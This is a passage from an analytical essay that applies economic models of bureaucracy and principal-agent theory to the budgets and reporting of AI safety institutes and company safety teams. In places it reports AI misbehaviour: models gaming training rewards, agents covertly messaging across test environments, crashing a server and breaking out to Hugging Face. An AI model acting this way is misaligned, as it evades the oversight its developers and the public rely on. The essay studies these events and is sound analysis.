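| Budget-maximising bureau, single offer | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Slack-maximising bureau, single offer | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Budget-maximising bureau, government reveals its demand | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 625 |
| Budget-maximising bureau, government conceals it | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Sole contractor, government reveals its demand | 13 | 978 | 444 | 178 |
| Sole contractor, government conceals it | 13 | 622 | 444 | 533 |

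For a government, the contractor does too few tests and is worse than the bureau under either kind of oversight. A bureau can also do too few tests. When *d* is 0.25 and the committee reveals its demand, the institute still does 25 tests, although the efficient number is now 32.

A committee can't conceal its demand for ever, because each year's decision shows something about what it would pay, but it has other ways to protect itself. *The sponsor strikes back* argues that a sponsor gains by understating its demand, either by deception or by publicly committing to a lower figure. If the government in Niskanen's original model claimed that *a* was 60 rather than 100, the head would offer 20 tests for £800,000.

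Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied the power of someone who can put a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to voters. That power shrinks when voters would still have something they like after refusing. Suppose the government can turn down the institute's offer and still get last year's 10 tests for £300,000, a net gain of £600,000. The head must now leave the government at least that much, and the most she can get is £1.5 million for 30 tests.

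Niskanen made his sponsor passive because legislators tend to join the committees whose subjects they care about, so the people overseeing a bureau want more of its services than the legislature as a whole does. Miller and Moe worked through an extreme version, in which such a committee reveals its demand and needs only a bare majority to approve the budget. In the example, the bureau then runs 40 tests, exactly as Niskanen predicted. Miller and Moe concluded that a legislature is mostly to blame for an oversized bureau because it chose enthusiasts to oversee it.

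### Dunleavy's alternative

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large budgets in the first place. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, complained that Niskanen used "budget" in more than one sense without noticing. Dunleavy set out his own theory most fully in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), which separates three main kinds of budget:

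- The core budget pays for the agency's own running costs, such as salaries and rent.
- The bureau budget adds the money that the agency pays to private firms and individuals.
- The programme budget adds the money that it passes to other public bodies to spend.

A hypothetical testing institute spends £20 million on its own staff and computers, pays £15 million to contractors and passes £30 million to another agency. Its core budget is £20 million, its bureau budget £35 million and its programme budget £65 million. If the government adds £10 million for the other agency, the institute's programme budget grows by 15%, but its head gets no new staff and is accountable for more spending.

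Lobbying for a bigger budget also takes effort, and one official's effort may not change the result. Suppose a bigger budget would be worth £10,000 to her in comfort and career prospects, and her lobbying has a one in ten chance of securing it. The lobbying is then worth £1,000 to her, so she won't bother if it takes time and favours she values at £2,000.

Dunleavy thought senior officials want interesting work, high status and a place near the centre of power, preferably in a small unit that advises on policy. They can get this by reorganising the agency and handing its routine work to other agencies or contractors. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping, and it leads to the opposite of Niskanen's prediction. In Niskanen's model, the head of a testing institute would keep every routine test because each one brings in money. A head who behaved as Dunleavy expected would give those tests to a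 contractor, keep a small research group and accept a smaller programme budget in exchange.

### How the theories did

Niskanen proposed testing his model by comparing public and private suppliers of the same service, such as hospitals or rubbish collection. Miller and Moe cite several studies from the 1970s that found public bureaus less efficient. But those findings fit the slack model better than Niskanen's main case, in which the bureau produces too much but wastes nothing. They would also fit a bureau that had reached the limit of its sponsor's demand.

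The idea of the enthusiastic committee has less support. Miller and Moe note that research on American budgeting had long described the committees that approve spending as frugal, although there were signs by the early 1980s that enthusiasts were winning more of the seats.

André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected appraisals of the whole theory in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). In one chapter, Robert Young found little connection between the growth of a bureau's budget and its officials' careers, which undercuts the main reason officials were supposed to want growth. Colin Campbell and Donald Naulls also argued that the theory had limits, using officials' own views of their roles and careers. In his own chapter, Niskanen gave up the assumption that officials maximise the total budget and proposed that they maximise the discretionary part, which is close to what Migué and Bélanger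 had argued in 1974. The idea that officials exploit their knowledge of costs survived, but not the idea that they use it to make their agencies as large as possible.

Staff figures offer some support for Dunleavy. American federal employment rose only from 2.24 million in 1959 to 2.48 million about twenty years later. Dunleavy cites figures showing that, over roughly the same period, the share of employees in the bottom four of eighteen grades fell from 40% to 21%, while the share in the top five rose from 6.5% to 14%. Senior officials shedding routine work would fit this pattern, but so would office machines replacing clerks, or departments promoting people to get around limits on pay.

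Dunleavy also uses the example of British council housing. At the peak of the building boom in 1966–67, architects employed by local councils designed only half of the new homes, and private architects and building contractors designed the rest. In Birmingham the council's architects did little but draft and supervise contracts. By 1973 the programme was half the size, and council architects designed 75% of the homes. Their budget had fallen, but their work had become more interesting. Councils had contracted out design work during the boom because the programme grew faster than their staff, so the contracting doesn't show that their architects wanted to get rid of the work.

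The most direct test of bureau-shaping concerned the Next Steps agencies, which the British government began creating in 1988 to take over executive work from its departments. On Dunleavy's theory, senior civil servants should have encouraged the change, because it relieved them of management and left them free to advise ministers. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments. They concluded that politicians had played the larger part in creating the agencies, and that senior officials did more management afterwards. Some officials liked management, and people several grades below them did much of the detailed policy work for which, on Dunleavy's theory, senior officials compete.

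Retired officials may misremember their motives, and they have reputations to protect, which is partly why Dunleavy relied on budget figures. But Marsh and colleagues' finding about who started the reform is less open to this doubt than what officials told them about their preferences. It is also more damaging to Dunleavy's model, because officials may well have the preferences he attributed to them and still have little say over the shape of their agencies.

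### The British and American institutes

Britain's AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its budget at about £66 million a year, after a grant of £240 million in 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems. The announcement doesn't specify a period for the funding, but spread over three years it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

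The American institute, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

AISI's growth is consistent with Niskanen's prediction, but also with the institute being exactly the right size. Suppose the government comes to value testing more, and *a* rises from 100 to 120. The efficient number of tests rises from 20 to 25, and the number a budget-maximiser would do rises from 40 to 50, so both grow by a quarter. There was an obvious reason for demand to rise in 2026. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes that year's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as background to the new funding.

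According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade body also called for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury. In the United States, OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Niskanen expected bureaus to campaign for bigger budgets together with their suppliers, as a defence ministry might with arms makers. Here, some of the lobbying came from a company whose models the centre tests. Such a company may want a trusted body to vouch for its products, or may prefer a government institute it already knows to a stricter regulator. It could have either motive even if the institute's staff were not trying to expand their agency.

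An AISI official who wanted a larger agency might also have hoped for more from the same budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. The Treasury also put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab. Dividing the money among several bodies fits Niskanen's preference for competing bureaus, but these bodies will do different jobs, so none of them gives the Treasury a rival price for testing AI models.

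The biggest misfit between the model and AISI is that the institute can't decide how many tests to do, because it relies on developers to provide AI models voluntarily. Suppose that in the original example developers allow only 15 tests a year. The government would pay up to £1.275 million for them, and they would cost £525,000. A head who wanted only size would still end up with £750,000 of slack, because she couldn't turn the money into more tests. AISI would probably put extra funding into research if it didn't also get extra access. That may be money well spent, since research is part of its job, but the Treasury would struggle to tell slack from output.

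Costs are a little easier to see. AISI has disclosed that Zero Energy, its simulated company network, took months to build but is cheap to run. If most tests are like this, costs hardly rise with the number of runs, and the institute is closer to Niskanen's demand-limited case than to his budget-limited one. The Treasury could ask what each new test cost to build and compare that with what contractors charge.

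Bureau-shaping is harder to judge. Building Zero Energy is the kind of work that Dunleavy thought senior people would keep for themselves, but it is also what the government pays AISI to do. How AISI spends the new money should provide better evidence. If its leaders are bureau-shapers, they will hand routine pre-release tests to contractors and keep the research. If they can't hire specialists fast enough, they may have to contract out the interesting work too, and their own experts could end up supervising contracts, as Birmingham's architects did.

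These models were built to explain how agencies get large budgets by knowing more about their costs than the legislature does. CAISSI presumably has this advantage over Congress, but it has not gained a large budget or even stable leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

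The Senate committee that handles that appropriation does monitor spending. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* requires agencies to report any programme that runs more than 10% over cost, and inspectors general to review grants and contracts. These rules catch spending above the planned amount, but they wouldn't catch an agency that inflated the plan itself.

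Niskanen's bureau also has a single sponsor, while CAISI answers to several. Congress funds it and it belongs to the Commerce Department, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it. Under the plan, three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and report to those two officials. The officials in Dunleavy's model would welcome a move closer to power. But according to the report, the idea came from the administration, which wanted better coordination. This is closer to what Marsh and colleagues found in Britain, where politicians did most of the reshaping.

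The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics of the new reporting line told the Associated Press that officials might tone down or suppress findings to please the tech industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. A sponsor in Niskanen's model could never face this trade-off between reliable findings and funding, because the bureau hides only the cost of its work.

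## The size of a safety team inside a firm

Niskanen's model of a government bureau may not apply to a developer's safety team, even though both have a yearly budget and sell nothing. In the model, a bureau produces twice the efficient output because it has a single sponsor, no competitors and costs that only its head knows, and because nobody can judge it by its profits. Each of these conditions can fail in a company.

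### From bureau to firm

A safety team usually has a single sponsor, the executives who set its budget, so it fits Niskanen's model better in this respect than CAISI, which answers to Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a board committee a part in overseeing decisions about risk, but overseeing those decisions does not mean paying for the tests behind them. Executives have much more power than Niskanen's sponsor, who could only accept or refuse an offer. They can replace the team's head, lend the team more people or divide its work among other teams.

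An in-house safety team has a monopoly on some tests but not others. For example, no outsider could bid to run the tests that OpenAI built from its own failed experiments, but several organisations could test a model's knowledge of virology.

Costs are less hidden in a firm than in government. Executives see the payroll and decide how much computing power each team gets, but they have more trouble judging how much testing is enough. If the head of the safety team says a hacking test needs 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, an executive can look up the price of the extra tokens but has to take her word that the smaller test would miss something.

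A safety team earns no revenue that would show whether it is too big or too small. But the executives who fund it answer to investors, who gain from a safety test only if it protects or raises the firm's profits. This difference changes the predicted size of the team more than any of the others.

### A firm that gains half the benefit

Suppose a developer faces the same figures as the government institute in the earlier example. In thousands of pounds, *Q* tests are worth *B* = 100*Q* − *Q*² to everyone and cost *C* = 20*Q* + *Q*². The developer gains only half of *B*, because the other half goes to people whom a dangerous model might harm and who pay the developer nothing. An executive who knows the costs chooses *Q* to maximise

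0.5*B* − *C* = 30*Q* − 1.5*Q*²

One more test adds 30 − 3*Q*, which reaches zero at 10 tests. The efficient number is still 20, and the budget-maximising institute did 40. With the same tests at the same cost, a team is therefore half the efficient size in a firm and twice the efficient size in a government.

Liability would increase the number of tests by making the firm pay for harm it now leaves to others. If *s* is the firm's share of the benefit, it does (50*s* − 10)/(1 + *s*) tests, or none if *s* is 0.2 or less. A law that made the firm pay for half of the harm it now ignores would raise *s* from 0.5 to 0.75, and the firm would do about 16 tests. The effect of liability is limited, though, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. Its shareholders lose the same amount whether an accident does damage worth ten times the firm's value or a thousand times.

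Reputation could have a similar effect. If each test earns the firm customer trust worth £15,000, the firm runs 15 tests, and at £30,000 it runs the efficient 20. But customers can only reward testing they can see. If they know that the firm tests its models but not how much, it earns the same trust for 10 tests as for 20.

The head of the safety team may also want a bigger team than the executive does. If she maximises her budget, as in Niskanen's model, and makes the executive a single offer, the executive accepts anything that leaves the firm no worse off. The head can therefore add tests until 0.5*B* equals *C*, which happens at exactly 20 tests.

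| Who decides | Tests | Cost (£000) | Worth to everyone, minus cost (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, firm gains half the benefit | 10 | 300 | 600 |
| Same, with trust worth £15,000 a test | 15 | 525 | 750 |
| Executive, firm gains three-quarters | 16 | 576 | 768 |
| Budget-maximising safety head, firm gains half | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| Budget-maximising head of a government institute | 40 | 2,400 | 0 |

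The result in the fourth row is perfect only because the share is exactly half. At three-quarters, the same head would do about 31 tests. But in any firm that ignores part of the harm, a safety head who exaggerates what she needs moves the number of tests towards the efficient level, at least at first. People outside a developer therefore have less reason to worry about an empire-builder in its safety team than taxpayers have to worry about one at a public institute.

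But she would need the power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and an executive who sees the payroll and can move her staff is unlikely to give her that power. In the example, a real firm would probably end up closer to 10 tests than 20.

### What managers like to spend money on

The executive in that calculation cares only about profit. In *Managerial Discretion and Business Behavior* (1963), Oliver Williamson assumed that managers also value staff beyond what it adds to profit, because a large staff brings them status and security. In his model, they keep hiring even when a new employee costs more than she brings in, as long as profits stay above the minimum that shareholders will accept.

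Suppose each pound spent on testers gives the executive as much pleasure as 25p of profit. He runs 14 tests instead of 10, and the firm's gain from testing falls from £150,000 to £126,000, a drop shareholders would hardly notice. In a bad year they insist on the highest possible profit, so he goes back to 10. Williamson's model therefore predicts that a safety team will grow in good years and shrink in bad ones, even if the danger from the AI models hasn't changed.

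The size of a safety team depends on whether the executive in charge likes having testers on staff. Engineers who launch a product bring him credit, while testers who delay it may only annoy him. If each pound spent on testers feels to him like spending £1.25, he runs about 7 tests, fewer than an executive who cared only about profit would.

Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) traces the money for such habits to free cash flow, the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that is worth more than it costs. Managers would rather spend this cash than pay it out to shareholders, because growth gives them more power and often more pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which kept exploring in the early 1980s when the returns no longer justified it. Debt, or the need to raise new money, limits this spending because lenders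 and investors can refuse to fund it.

A developer that has to raise billions for its next training run has no free cash flow in Jensen's sense, so its investors can press for cuts. Jensen thought this pressure was healthy, and it probably was for spending on oil wells. But it pushes an AI developer back towards the 10 safety tests that suit its investors, which leaves people outside the firm less protected. A safety team is also easier to cut than a team with sales figures, because it can only point to accidents that didn't happen.

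*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, considers how divisions compete for a firm's capital. A division's manager can spend time making herself attractive to other employers, which forces the chief executive to offer her something to stay. Managers of weak divisions do this more because they lose less by neglecting their work. A month spent this way might cost a product head £1 million in sales, while the head of a safety team would lose nothing that shows in the accounts. Paying these managers more would use up cash the chief executive would rather control himself, so he gives them larger investment budgets instead, mostly at the investors' expense. The weak divisions end up with too much capital.

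The theory predicts that a safety team led by people whom rivals want to hire will get generous resources. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The pledge roughly fit the prediction, but the team never got the promised resources, according to Fortune (2024). It lasted less than a year, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024 after both leaders resigned.

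OpenAI's promise fits Scharfstein and Stein's model, but its failure to deliver doesn't. In the model, the manager actually receives the capital and stays because of it, whereas OpenAI could delay its payment and the leaders left anyway. Safety staff can also lose their jobs over outside contacts, rather than gain a stronger position from them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and one said he was told it was because of how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) also reports the company's explanation, a "significant breach of trust".

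### Accidents that don't happen

A year without an accident is weak evidence that a safety team is doing its job. Suppose a well-funded team keeps the chance of a serious accident to 2% a year, and a poorly funded one keeps it to 4%. The first team has about a 90% chance of going five years without a serious accident, and the second has about an 82% chance. An executive who initially thought he was equally likely to have either team would be only 53% confident after five such years that he had the better one. He will probably find it easier to count the tests the team has finished or the releases it has delayed.

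Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed what can go wrong when an employer rewards what it can count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) describes an employee who divides her effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For a tester, the measurable task might be finishing a list of standard tests before a release, and the other might be looking for dangers that nobody has put on a list. If the tester doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of standard tests is

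bonus = *v*₁ − *kv*₂

Here *v*₁ is the value of one more hour on the standard tests, *v*₂ is the value of one more hour of open-ended searching, and *k* is the number of hours of searching that the tester gives up for each extra hour on the standard tests. Suppose *v*₁ is £100 and *k* is one half. If an hour of searching is worth £60, the best bonus is £70. If it is worth £200, the best bonus is zero, and the developer should pay a fixed salary. If it is worth more than £200, the developer should discourage extra time on the standard tests. A tester who dislikes risk should get a smaller bonus still, because luck affects her results.

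Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another. The employer can then reward the first employee for results without drawing the second away from her work. For a developer, this would mean not giving release targets to the people who search for unknown dangers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Some let a model earn its reward by cheating, which Anthropic believes can make it more willing to cause harm elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments for people to check, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to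 the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after fixing them.

The multitask problem could explain the reviewers' mistakes, because new environments are easy to count and the harm from a bad one may not appear for months. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it judged or paid its reviewers, and overwork or vague criteria could have led to the same mistakes. The company also gave up visible progress for safety in February, when it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

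OpenAI did the opposite of what Holmström and Milgrom advise on dividing work. In July 2026 it put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. An executive responsible for both oversees research, whose results show up in benchmark scores and sales, and safety work, whose results are mostly invisible.

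Explaining the merger, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If working alongside the people who train a model makes safety work easier, *k* is negative, and rewarding one task increases effort on both. The merger could then be better for safety than separate teams. If the two kinds of work compete for the same people in the weeks before a launch, *k* is positive and safety suffers.

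David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, wrote in The Atlantic after three and a half years at the company that it "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, since a company can stop for serious dangers and still rush the routine work that would reveal them.

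### Rival bids and routine tests

An executive could use an outside bid to judge how much his own team's work should cost. Suppose the head of the team wants slack, meaning a budget larger than her costs, as in Migué and Bélanger's model. She runs 10 tests for £300,000 but asks for £450,000, the most they are worth to the firm. If a contractor offers to run the same tests for £360,000, she has to match the offer, and her slack falls from £150,000 to £60,000. The firm saves £90,000 and does as much testing as before.

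The effect of a rival bid is less welcome if she wants a large team. Without the bid, she can get the executive to pay for 20 tests, which leave the firm no better off. With the contractor available, he can refuse her and still gain £90,000, so she has to leave him at least that much, and the most he will accept is 16 tests. The firm saves money, but everyone else loses the protection of the other four tests.

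However, the price of outside work is rarely easy to compare with an in-house budget. Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, the equivalent of two years of one person's work, to study whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An OpenAI executive could compare that amount of work with what the company's own staff say such a study needs. But OpenAI will also supply the models, training records, computing power and researchers to answer questions, so Apollo's price would cover only part of the cost. An outside bid also can't show whether 10 tests are enough, which is the in-house knowledge the executive most lacks.

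Under Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model, researchers would hand routine tests to contractors and keep the interesting work. Developers' own accounts support this only weakly. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed its technical safety teams and projects. Several study interesting research questions, such as how to understand what happens inside a model. But the list also includes dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations, the standard tests that a bureau-shaper would give away. Apollo, an outside evaluator, was also assigned the kind of work that a bureau-shaper would keep.

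Software may be replacing Dunleavy's contractors. Anthropic built an automated review of all its training environments, and OpenAI uses AI systems to investigate suspicious behaviour by other AI systems. Researchers would presumably be glad to have this work automated, but so would a manager who cared only about cost. People are often left with the least interesting part, such as deciding whether an automated flag is a false alarm, which some of Anthropic's reviewers got wrong.

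### Headcounts, computing power and time

Counting a safety team's members would test the models' predictions about its size. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products.

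The available totals therefore come from outsiders. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, puts the count at about 373 of the more than 11,000 people employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

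This figure could be too high or too low. According to the summary, the count has no clear definition of safety work. Many safety staff do research and never test a model before release, so the number of testers is probably smaller. The count may also miss engineers who secure test networks but don't have "safety" in their job titles. The low figure for xAI is consistent with the findings of the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

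Changes over time are just as hard to follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged OpenAI to rebuild lost capacity in its safety teams. The institute's main recommendations to the company a year later don't mention this, but without published headcounts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had rebuilt any of that capacity. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026. This shows the company wanted more people, but not how many it had or how many were leaving.

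*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tries to measure safety's share of AI companies' research, but warns that the link between its measure and the real share is doubtful.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that a new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the AI models it watches. This figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team, but it is not a share of the company's total computing power. If a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 to run monitored models, the monitoring takes another 6 units, whereas a fifth of the total would be 20. That computing power is also used to catch bad behaviour as it happens, not to measure in advance what a model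 can do.

The figure does show that OpenAI will spend a lot on safety after an accident. Before the Hugging Face breach, it monitored what it considered its riskiest work and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company won't bill customers for the extra computing. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million, but the total cost is unknown.

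In terms of the earlier example, the breach may have raised *s*, the share of the benefit from safety work that OpenAI expected to gain. OpenAI lost weeks of training and faced much closer scrutiny, so preventing the next accident became worth more to it. Or the executives may have learned that an escape was more likely than they had thought, which would raise *B*. Either explanation fits a profit-seeking firm better than Niskanen's bureau, because spending rose when the company expected to lose more from accidents.

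Testing time is the least documented of the three. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and says that its requirements slow releases down. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses how many days its own staff spend on testing, though OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator was more than two weeks. A profit-seeking firm might well cut testing time before staff, because each day of delay costs it sales and gives rivals a chance to catch up, but there are no figures to test this.

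### Reorganisations and transfers

Without headcounts, the best evidence is what companies do with their teams when priorities change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that in both accounts separate senior researchers now lead the work on biological risk and on cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

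The newspaper reported that OpenAI was streamlining before selling shares to the public, which is when Jensen would expect investors to have the most influence over spending. But a change that kept everyone employed would have saved little money, so it is weak evidence for his theory. Dividing safety work by subject could even improve it, if biologists and security experts work better with colleagues in their own field. In Constantin's reading, the drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together. A safety head who could once ask for a single budget covering every risk would also find it harder to make the kind of offer that Niskanen's model requires.

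Anthropic moved far more people towards safety, temporarily reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. If the outside estimates are roughly right, the number of engineers reassigned was close to OpenAI's entire safety staff. The transfer began in early April, more than three months before Anthropic discovered the breaches that started in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic's reason was that its Mythos model had become valuable enough for skilled attackers to want to steal it, and that its own use of AI agents was growing faster than its defences.

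Scharfstein and Stein would have expected the product divisions to resist giving up 150 engineers for several months, and perhaps they did. But a chief executive who can move that many engineers has much more control over his divisions than the one in their model. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it expects many of its safety goals to require departments to work together, though that needn't mean moving people to new jobs. The small size of a permanent safety team may matter less if the firm can reinforce it quickly and its executives see the danger in time.

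Each team at Anthropic had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. By then the company had hardened its computing clusters and reduced the number of accounts with access to its models. Anthropic later admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only checked a sample of the records afterwards. One explanation, based on the multitask model, is that teams concentrated on what their criteria measured, and no team's criteria covered a contractor's network. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so it is also possible that the executives didn't think of it.

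## What in-house testers report, and to whom

Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who criticise OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, traces the events. In May a team noticed that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but it didn't understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a safety evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

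The company already had the information, so more testers might not have helped. Someone had to recognise its importance and pass it to a person able and willing to stop the tests.

As a finding passes from the tester to executives, the board and the public, somebody at each step may gain by softening it. A tester who reports a problem makes work for colleagues and may delay a launch they have spent months on. An executive who gives the board a mild version is more likely to get the release approved. The board may want to reassure investors and regulators. Some may instead gain by exaggerating, because a frightening report is a good argument for a bigger safety team.

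### Advice from people with other aims

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can convey to someone with different aims. In their model, the adviser can say anything without direct penalty, and the listener can't check it.

Suppose the risk from a new AI model is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chief executive knows the risk, but the board has to choose how much caution to impose, also from 0 to 1, without knowing it. The board wants caution to equal the risk, while the chief executive wants it 0.1 lower. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the caution imposed and the caution they want.

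An in-house tester can't convey the exact risk to a board that wants more caution than he does. If the risk is 0.6 and he wants caution of 0.5, he would report 0.5 to a board that believed him. A board that expected this would add 0.1 to whatever he reported, so he would report 0.4 instead, and so on until the board could learn nothing from his numbers.

A vaguer report can work. Suppose the board takes "low" to mean a risk below 0.7 and "high" to mean a risk above it, and sets its caution at the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a risk of 0.7, the tester would like caution of 0.6, equally far from both. He prefers 0.35 at any lower risk and 0.85 at any higher one, so he has no reason to lie.

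If preferences differ by *b*, the adviser can make *N* distinguishable reports only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table gives the most informative outcome in three cases.

| Difference in preferences | Ranges of risk the board can tell apart | Caution the board chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, 0.87 to 1 | 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.7, 0.7 to 1 | 0.35 or 0.85 |
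| 0.3 | None | 0.5 |

At 0.3, the board can't rely on even a simple report of "low" or "high". Wherever the board draws the line between the two, the chief executive would call a risk just above the line "low", so the board learns nothing from the report and picks the middle.

An adviser who wants less caution than the board gives more precise warnings than reassurances. If their preferences differ by 0.1, "high" covers only the top 30% of risks, while "low" covers everything from trivial to fairly serious. The model therefore predicts that the board will learn of grave findings but will be unable to tell moderately bad ones from harmless ones.

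A tester who wants more caution than her boss has the opposite problem. With the same difference of 0.1, her dividing line is at 0.3, and she calls every model above it "dangerous". An executive who hears that word about most models can't tell a moderate problem from an emergency.

### Evidence that a tester could hide

A hacking test produces scores and transcripts, so testers can support their reports with evidence. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) describes a firm whose owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor may find proof of something, and can hide it but not forge it. If the proof would hurt the worker, the worker can offer the supervisor something to keep quiet.

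Suppose a finding would delay a launch and cost the head of the product team a $100,000 bonus. He can't pay the tester cash to keep quiet, but he can find her a place on an attractive project or support her promotion. If such favours are worth half as much to her as they cost him, he can offer her favours she values at up to $50,000. To prevent the deal, the company has to make reporting worth more than that to her, or cut his bonus. If his bonus were $40,000, reporting would only have to be worth more than $20,000 to her. In Tirole's model, the owner always does at least as well by making these deals unprofitable as by tolerating them, though this may mean paying a smaller bonus for launching on time.

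The assumption that nobody can forge evidence matters because a tester offered a large reward for bad news could look for odd conditions in which any AI model fails, and the company would then pay for false alarms.

A stake in the launch can influence a tester even if nobody offers her a favour. Many employees of AI developers hold shares in their company, so a tester may lose money by reporting a problem. Her manager may have a stake too. In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, making the same person responsible for the safety staff and many of the people they oversee.

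OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews test results and judges whether safeguards are good enough. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 the company brought all governance of catastrophic risks under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The short terms should make collusion harder, because favours depend on relationships that take time to build. But leaders also step down at about the time they have learned where to look for problems. OpenAI described the short terms as a balance between continuity and fresh perspectives.

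### The right to stop a release

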